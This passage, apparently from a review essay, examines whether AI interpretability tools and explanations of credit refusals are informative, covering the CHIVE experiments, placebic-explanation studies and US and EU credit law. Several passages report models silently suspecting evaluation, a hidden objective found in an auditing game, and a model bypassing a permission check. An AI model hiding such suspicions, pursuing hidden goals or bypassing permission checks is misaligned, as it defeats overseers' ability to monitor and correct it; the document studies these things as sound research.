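LIT beat the baseline on some subjects, such as athletes' sports with Llama 3 (0.84 against 0.76), but did worse on others. On average, a good score on this test is not evidence that a verbaliser has extracted anything beyond what is in the input.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama 3 given these reconstructions again answered about 64 per cent of the questions correctly. A verbaliser could succeed in the same way, by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

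To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the target's, they trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented countries and foods. The verbaliser had never seen these biographies, and both methods scored zero on every question. In another version, the people had realistic attributes that matched their names, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. Its score fell to 3 per cent after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people so that names gave no clue, so its earlier correct answers had apparently come from the names.

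The activations may not have contained the facts, which would also explain the zero scores. In a similar experiment, a simple classifier that read the target's activations directly got only 18 to 38 per cent of the answers right, on questions with at most ten possible answers. The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not, yet LIT gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but any knowledge in them came from the verbaliser, because the target knew none of the answers.

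### The toolmakers' evidence

These experiments did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on tasks such as inferring a user's occupation, and the descriptions became more informative during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tasks too, so they use the tasks only to compare NLAs with one another. Their main evidence that the tool is useful comes from investigations of Claude models.

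In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and later found that someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the descriptions indicated a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This experiment is better evidence than a plausible description because it connects the description's content to the output.

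They also looked for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. In real coding sessions, the descriptions indicated it 4 per cent of the time. Making prompts more realistic never raised the measured suspicion and often lowered it. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results are equally consistent with an activation that only registers artificial wording, even if the model has no belief about being tested.

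In an auditing game, investigators with an NLA could find a model's hidden objective without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA helped investigators connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

### Finding unexpected behaviour and its cause

The investigations of Claude had no text-only baseline. For *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues built a system that provides one, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Karvonen had led work on activation oracles and the other three had helped to develop NLAs, so they had every reason to hope that the tools would do well. CHIVE works in four steps:

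1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. Opus edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
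4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one investigation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often Gemma made this kind of error after various edits.

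| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| The function without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| "upper" and "lower" instead of "max" and "min" | 57% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min" | 3% |

The misleading names were the main cause. The experiments also showed that the surrounding program was not the cause, and that even a correct comment did little to counter the names. This explanation is informative because it predicts new cases, adds information that isn't in the transcript, and rules out competing explanations.

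Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts, and don't assume that CHIVE's written explanations are correct. They turn these effects into claims that an edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They keep a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because Opus had considered them worth testing. After removing claims with vague causes, effects that did not recur and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

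### Three tools against a transcript

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. With the NLA or the sparse autoencoder, each use covered up to 32 tokens that the predictor chose.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

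| What the predictor received | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied how often Opus could use the tools and how many tokens it could examine. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, all within the margin of error. A change of −0.012 means the predictor ranks about 12 fewer pairs correctly in every thousand. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims without the quality filters.

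The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. Testing only edits that made no difference would therefore have made the NLA appear to improve accuracy by seven points.

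In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Opus considered this likely when it saw only the transcript. When it also saw the NLA's descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, because the descriptions referred to famous streamers and xqc is one.

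### Cause and behaviour without the link

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but lacked the connection between them. A language model that judged the NLA descriptions found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). The figure was still only 1.2 per cent when the judge read the descriptions of every token, so poor choice of tokens does not explain the result.

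Looser hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so the hints carried some information. A predictor that used only their frequency would have an AUROC of 0.60. But adding the hints to predictions based on the transcript, which scored 0.77 on this set of claims, raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The descriptions mostly repeated clues the predictor could already find in the transcript.

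In the function example, a description might mention "max", "min" and a random number between them, but these are all in the transcript, as is the wrong range. A list of active concepts doesn't show whether Gemma would still make the mistake with other names. Sparse autoencoder labels had the same weakness in Pando, where they named entries on the form whether or not the model's rule used them.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

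Supporters of these tools often recommend them for generating hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA this way in the Russian case. A tool can be useful for this even if many of its descriptions are wrong, but it should suggest some causes that an investigator would not have thought of without it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published NLA investigations. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five possible causes, ten times each. The models' training had ended before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows in how many of the ten attempts the reported cause came first or among the first three.

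| Behaviour | Reported cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | Untranslated answers in the training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model plans the rhyme in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer | The model memorised it in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

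The test is a useful baseline for claims of discovery. If a model can guess the cause from a short description of the behaviour, the tool's suggestion was not very surprising. But the test covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have hinted at them. The older models may also have learned in training that Claude plans its rhymes, which researchers had reported in 2025.

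A correct guess among three also does not yet explain the decision. Opus 4.5 put the translation fault first in only 3 of 10 attempts, so an investigator relying on it would usually have started with a different hypothesis. A tool that moved the right cause to the top of the list would be informative even if it suggested nothing new. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always include an approximately correct cause in its first 10 to 100 guesses. If so, investigators mostly need help choosing between hypotheses. The CHIVE claims test whether tools provide that help, and the tools failed. Generating hypotheses is still useful for other work, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for anything odd.

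### Whether the test suits the tools

All three tools had helped in earlier experiments on models with implanted behaviours, where training often leaves a concept in the activations that has no source in the prompt. For example, if a researcher has trained a model to keep the word "moon" secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of an answer but absent from the conversation. The causes that CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, so they don't stand out in this way. Another possible reason, suggested by a reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, is that some of the behaviours come from simple correlations in the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect.

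The predictors could also only read activations, not change them, so editing "rabbit" to "mouse" would have broken the rules. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this limit because changing the prompt would reveal the answer and changing the activations would nearly reveal it. Their result therefore does not apply to methods that intervene in the network. It also does not show how much better the predictions could have been, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

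The most important objection is that these questions can be answered without a tool, because anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. The tools matter most where that is impossible. A co-author comments on the forum that he considers the test fair and now thinks the tools are less useful and reliable than he did before, but that he had expected most from them in a different setting. He would rather use them to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Researchers could in principle find this out by comparing a model's behavior in realistic and unrealistic tests, but it is very hard to build a realistic test in which a model has the opportunity to kill somebody.

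That limits what the negative result proves, but it is not evidence that the tools help in the harder cases. Developers already use such readings in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* discusses a claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. That is a counterfactual claim, the kind on which the tools gave no uplift. Most of the case studies in system cards also do not report what someone reading only the transcript would have concluded. The researchers still value the tools but recommend treating causal claims based on them as "suggestive evidence".

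### Newer autoencoders

The most favourable comparison so far was published by Bazzani and Mossing in November 2026. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and chose three facts that a text may reveal indirectly: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They removed texts that gave the answer away. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from the NLA descriptions than from the texts, so the descriptions were informative to Qwen. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model had less to gain from the descriptions. The verbaliser may also have learned some of these inferences in its own training, the problem Li and colleagues found with other methods.

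Another of their tests involved a counterfactual. Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option in every question except the last, where it marked a wrong one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA description whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, and changes to the tool that helped on most other tests did not help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing cite the CHIVE result and suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

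They also found that two other scores, one for the period of a book and one for methods of solving mathematical problems, declined late in training while reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a description can become better at identifying an activation while becoming less useful to a reader. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports a different trade-off, in which NLA descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour during training but also contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations that would fit it, rather than a single best guess. It kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

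To reduce false details, Bazzani and Mossing penalised them throughout training, but the descriptions became vague. For example, one text was an announcement of an event for students of Korean at Cornell. The ordinary NLA's description wrongly located the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised version produced only "likely university setting". Applying the penalty only in a short final phase reduced false claims with much less vagueness.

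### Models trained to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also be used as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model their own transcripts with one claim at a time, and trained them to answer yes or no. The larger model had investigated its own behaviour. After training, both models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts.

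The training also carried over to planted hints, although it had not included any. In one test, a user described a dispute and gave an opinion on who was at fault, and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9 per cent of those where it had not. Hase and Potts had found almost no transfer in the opposite direction, from hints to ordinary questions, so it may be better to start with varied examples.

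Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A model could improve at yes-or-no predictions without privileged information, by learning from thousands of examples how it tends to behave. To check, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen3-8B that Qwen received. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Earlier results on planted hints conflict. Felix Binder and others found no advantage for self-prediction in 2024, while Belinda Li and others found one in 2026 with the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Privileged information, if there is any, may show up with fewer examples on a narrow task. Mayne and colleagues'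 small advantage for a model's own explanations also came from simpler decisions and from models without this special training.

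## Experiments on people who receive empty explanations

Language models did most of the predicting in the tests so far, but most explanations are meant for people. People may accept an explanation and even act on it without learning anything from it.

### The photocopier

The best-known evidence comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Just before 120 people put their money into a university copier in New York, an experimenter asked each of them to let the experimenter go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is empty because everyone at a copier has to make copies. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

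| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic", after the placebo. In their view, people follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, and they think about the reason only when the favour inconveniences them.

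The samples were small. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, gives a standard error of 14 percentage points for this 33-point difference. The evidence that the effect disappears for large favours is even weaker. The post also criticises popular accounts for leaving out the large favours. Across both sizes of favour, the real reason did help more than the empty one, with 62.5 per cent of people agreeing, compared with 50 per cent for the empty reason and 37.5 per cent for no reason.

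Folkes partially replicated the experiment in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also at copying machines, but did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

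### Placebic explanations in software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with an app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read about calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

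| People out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who received placebic explanations felt that they understood the app's algorithm, but the app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm.

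Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and did not test for statistical significance. Their placebic text was also not entirely empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

People don't accept every poor explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that explanations with little human meaning made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. The explanations in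 both studies were strange or false, though, which may make them easier to reject than a bland restatement.

### When people notice a circle

Even young children can reject a circular explanation if the circularity is obvious enough. Corriveau and Kurkul (2014) describe an earlier experiment in which children aged five to ten heard circular and non-circular explanations of, for example, why polar bears are white. The five-year-olds had only a fragile preference for the non-circular ones. With easier material, even three-year-olds choose the better explanation. But the magazine The Psychologist reports a 2014 experiment by Mercier, Bernard and Clément in which older children valued a circular argument more than no argument, while three-year-olds did not. The magazine suggests that the older children took the argument as a sign of authority.

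Adults have more trouble recognizing a circular explanation when it includes technical language. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, asked 260 adults how much insight they got from one-sentence explanations of four things, including vocal cords. The plain circular version said that vocal cords change pitch by making the voice higher or lower. The technical version said that they change the frequency of vibrations in the air, which is the same fact in physics terms. The genuine explanation said that muscles in the throat stretch or shorten them. On a 100-point scale, the technical version scored about 12 points higher than the plain one, and the genuine explanation scored about 20 points higher than the plain one. In each person's first rating alone, the technical version did not score significantly lower than the genuine explanation.

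A bank could use the same device by replacing "your score was too low" with "your estimated creditworthiness fell below the model's decision threshold".

Meyer and Keil don't think that people are simply fooled, because the technical version indicates what a real explanation would have to cover, namely how vocal cords change the frequency. Taylor similarly argues that "dormitive virtue" directs attention to the opium. In a second experiment, people who found such sentences insightful also tended to rate them as helpful for narrowing down the mechanism and for finding out more. Those who already knew the physics rated them about as highly as those who didn't. But nobody had to search for anything, so the experiment measured only how useful the sentences seemed, and an empty sentence might also seem useful.

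### Asking people to predict the model

A more direct test is to ask people what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first such test that isolated the effect of the explanations. Thirty-two trained undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of classifier, one that judged film reviews and one that used tables of personal data to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. There were two tests:

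- In forward simulation, users studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.
- In counterfactual simulation, users saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output.

In the forward test, users predicted the model's outputs on examples other than the ones explained, which prevented label leakage. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so users could not do well by simply giving the correct answers.

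Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested prototypes, which compare the input with a similar known case, and decision-boundary explanations, which show edits that would reverse the output. A fifth method combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers grouped first by data and then by test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
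|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and we would expect one such result by chance among twenty comparisons. The margins of error are mostly eight to eleven points, so some of the other methods may help too. Users also saw everything twice, and the extra study could have improved their second round of predictions. A group that received empty explanations in the second round would have shown how much of the improvement came from extra study.

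An anchor gives users no help with a review that its rule doesn't cover. In one case, the model judged a film review positive, and the anchor named the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that judgment. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied.

Users also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve users' predictions.

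### Experiments with an empty-explanation group

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, included the missing control. They asked 189 people to choose the best age, from 62 to 70, for imaginary Americans to start their state pension. A calculator supplied the correct answers, and in ten practice cases everyone saw its answer after choosing. A third got nothing more, a third also got a placebic explanation, and a third also got what the researchers call an actionable one. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable one was that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. Other placebic explanations just listed the factors involved, like the bank's list of everything on the form.

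Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations. The average error per choice was 2.87 years for the group that had received no explanations, 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.52 for the actionable group. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant. The placebic group's error was statistically equivalent to that of the group that had received no explanations.

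Satisfaction with the software agent was practically the same for both kinds of explanation, although the result only just passed the test for equivalence. The other two ratings, of the practice session and of how much the explanations had helped, showed neither a reliable difference nor equivalence. These ratings correlated with performance, but participants had already seen their test results when they answered, so they may have given the agent credit for their own success.

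The same researchers taught chess tactics in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Their placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and the actionable one for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The placebic group did well in practice, when the agent recommended moves, but its average score fell by 21 per cent in the test. The actionable group's score rose by 2 per cent and was significantly higher than the placebic group's. Again, the ratings did not differ significantly. This result is less reliable because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

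Based on the copier study, the researchers had expected people to find placebic explanations more satisfying than none, but people did not in either experiment. When an empty explanation does satisfy people, their ratings won't show that it is empty.

People who understood the subject wrote the explanations in both experiments, so the results show that readers can use an informative explanation, but not whether current tools produce one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation that programs can generate: attributions, counterfactuals with a single altered value, and counterfactuals with a range of values. Compared with no explanation, only counterfactuals with a range significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated. A range covers more cases than a single value, so the result fits the theory that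 an explanation is more informative if it specifies the model's decisions across a region of inputs. However, the experiment had no placebic group, and a significant result for one kind of explanation doesn't prove that it is better than the others.

### Felt and measured understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that explanations improve people's subjective understanding but that their effect on trust is unclear. The improvement in subjective understanding may not last. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Chromik and others in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after taking a test on it.

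The gap was large in Hong and Roth's experiment, where explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Some participants' notes suggest how this happens. On easy follow-up questions, they had already guessed that the model would repeat its answer, and they took the explanation as further support for that guess. Hong and Roth did not include an empty explanation, so nobody knows how much of the confidence came from what the explanations said and how much from having something to read. (With language models in place of human readers, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that it came from the presence of text.)

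### Surprise

Wong and Weiner (1981) found in *When People Ask "Why" Questions* that people look for causes especially after unexpected outcomes and failures, and a refused loan is often both. Foster and Keane (2015) argue in *Why Some Surprises Are More Surprising Than Others* that the harder an event is to explain, the more it surprises people. A missing wallet is less surprising than a missing belt because people immediately think of theft.

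A reader's feeling of surprise is an unreliable measure of how informative an explanation is. The bank employee's story about job security could make the refusal seem unsurprising to the applicant without telling her anything about the model. An informative explanation could make the refusal more surprising. Suppose she expected to be refused because of her debts, and then learns that the model ignored them and refused her for two late payments. She now knows more about the model but is more surprised by its decision. ARC's surprise accounting also judges an explanation by how much it reduces surprise, but it has two safeguards that a reader's feeling lacks, since it calculates surprise from stated probabilities and counts the explanation's length against it.

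Surprise is more useful for choosing which decisions to investigate, as in CHIVE's search for unexpected behaviour. But this approach misses decisions that look right and are made for bad reasons. The network that recognised dogs by their bamboo background gave the expected answer for every such picture, so nobody would have asked for an explanation.

### What the control group adds

Eiband and colleagues recommend using placebic (empty) explanations as a baseline in future experiments. Suppose a bank tests its explanations on three groups of applicants, who predict its decisions on altered forms. Those given no explanation get 70 per cent right, those given an empty explanation of the same length and tone get 74, and those given the real one get 80. The content of the real explanation then accounts for six of the ten points of improvement. The other four come from receiving any text at all,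 perhaps because it leads people to study the form more carefully. Without the group given empty explanations, the bank would have attributed all ten points to the content.

Ratings of satisfaction or trust cannot replace this comparison. Meyer and Keil found that people give lower ratings to blatantly circular explanations, but readers can still rate an explanation highly when it has taught them nothing.

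The control also cannot separate learning about the model from learning about the subject. In the pension experiment, learning how pensions work was the same as learning to predict the calculator, because the calculator was right. A bank's model makes mistakes, so applicants who learn about sensible lending from an explanation could predict the model better than those given an empty one, without learning anything about this model. To rule that out, researchers need test cases in which the model decides differently from a sensible lender, like the wrong outputs in Hase and Bansal's experiment, or another group that receives borrowed explanations, as in Mayne and colleagues' test.

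### Reasons that serve other purposes

The copier experiment may be about courtesy, in which case it is weak evidence about whether people mistake empty reasons for informative ones. On this reading, someone who says "because I have to make copies" is being polite and acknowledging that jumping a queue needs a justification. The person who agrees may have noticed that the reason is empty and decided that five pages don't matter.

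That criticism of how people use the experiment is fair, and other findings support it. Shymanski and colleagues describe work by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. In work by Lee and others, placebic explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. If an empty reason works by showing consideration, a machine may get little benefit from giving one.

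A bank may still have good reason to send a courteous letter with a refusal, and satisfaction ratings are a good way to find out whether applicants feel respected. But the bank may wrongly treat the same ratings as evidence that applicants understand its model. Eiband and colleagues quote Weller's warning that companies might use empty explanations "as a psychological tool to soothe users".

Explanations have to meet a higher standard when they are meant for accountability than when they are meant as a courtesy. Having to give a reason can make a decision-maker more careful, and it puts a claim on record that others can challenge later. But this works only if a reviewer can test the reason, as with the bank's answer about reversing the decision.

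## Reasons that credit and data protection law accept or reject

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give applicants the reasons for a refusal. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less, and that applicants could correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. Regulation B, which implements the Act, therefore has to specify which statements count as reasons.

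### Why a low score does not count

A lender must either include its reasons in the refusal notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The official text, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons to be "specific" and to be the "principal" ones behind the refusal. Statements that the lender followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", are "insufficient" even when they are true.

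The employee's story about job security fails too. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a bank refuses an application because of its score, the reasons must come from the scoring system, not from an employee's later judgment. The bank could cite the applicant's fourteen months in her job only if the model scored that entry and it was one of the main reasons for the refusal.

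It is less clear whether the bank could list everything on the form. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. This applicant's form has only four entries, so the bank could name them all, provided each was a principal reason.

Regulation B does not require the most useful of the four answers, the one about reversing the decision. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The direction is usually obvious, but "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples, leaves an applicant to guess whether an older or a newer car would have helped. She still learns of a factor she would probably never have guessed. The regulation puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, because the lender must disclose such a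 factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her.

### Choosing the principal reasons

Suppose the bank's model is a simple points system that adds up a number for each entry. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The bank can pick the entries on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole.

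| Entry | The applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 150 | 180 |
| Debts | 110 | 150 | 125 |
| Time in job | 130 | 140 | 130 |
| Payment record | 170 | 165 | 175 |
| Total | 560 | 605 | 610 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost 40 points on debts and 10 on time in her job. Compared with all applicants, she lost 30 on income, 15 on debts and 5 on her payment record. The bank could lawfully give either debts or income as the main reason for the same decision. Both notices would be accurate, because each compares her with a different group, but she would not know which group the bank had used. A sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* refers only to "other applicants". The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to her, since it shows that others got the loan with no more points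 for income than she had.

A neural network does not assign separate points to each entry, so the bank has to estimate each entry's contribution with an attribution method such as SHAP, which compares her with an average much as the second method does. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the result is a poor guide to what would happen if she changed the entry.

### The circulars on complex algorithms

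The CFPB addressed such models in two policy statements. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. An endnote added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

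Under the appendix to Regulation B, lenders can choose from a checklist of 23 common reasons in their notices or write in others, but ticking the closest one is not enough if it isn't the factor they used. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this rule to algorithms. If a lender refuses someone because its model counts her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it affects future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused a lender, CompuCredit, of limiting credit for customers who used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

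With this precision, an accurate notice could show the auditor whether the bank's model penalises the amount of debt or the ratio of debt to income. The answer about reversing the decision could not show this. The checklist includes "excessive obligations in relation to income" but has no box for the amount alone, so if the model scores only the amount, the bank has to write in its own reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it now wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would also enforce less, although states and other federal agencies share responsibility for enforcement.

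The practical loss is limited because the circulars never bound lenders by themselves. Regulation B and its official commentary still contain the ban on citing a low score, the duty to name the factors actually used and the warning against checking the closest box, and neither makes an exception for complex models. The withdrawal did remove the explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate their approximations.

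A revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes. None concerns refusal notices, but one affects what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover neutral practices that happen to disadvantage a protected group. If a notice reveals that a model penalises an occupation held mostly by women, then on the CFPB's reading that effect alone would not support a claim under the Act.

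### What one refused customer learned

The sample forms show what US regulators expect lenders to write, but not what lenders send. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records a real answer to a refused customer. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rates people's creditworthiness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to a fully automated decision of this importance to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

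Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation is hardly better than the bank's list of everything on the form, since she could not tell from it which facts had counted against her. It may not even have described the assessment behind the refusal, which had rated her unable to pay €10 a month, because the score she received indicated very good credit.

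An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, even though the company had supplied nothing further. An official body can therefore accept an answer as sufficient after a court has rejected it, though we cannot tell from one case how common such answers are.

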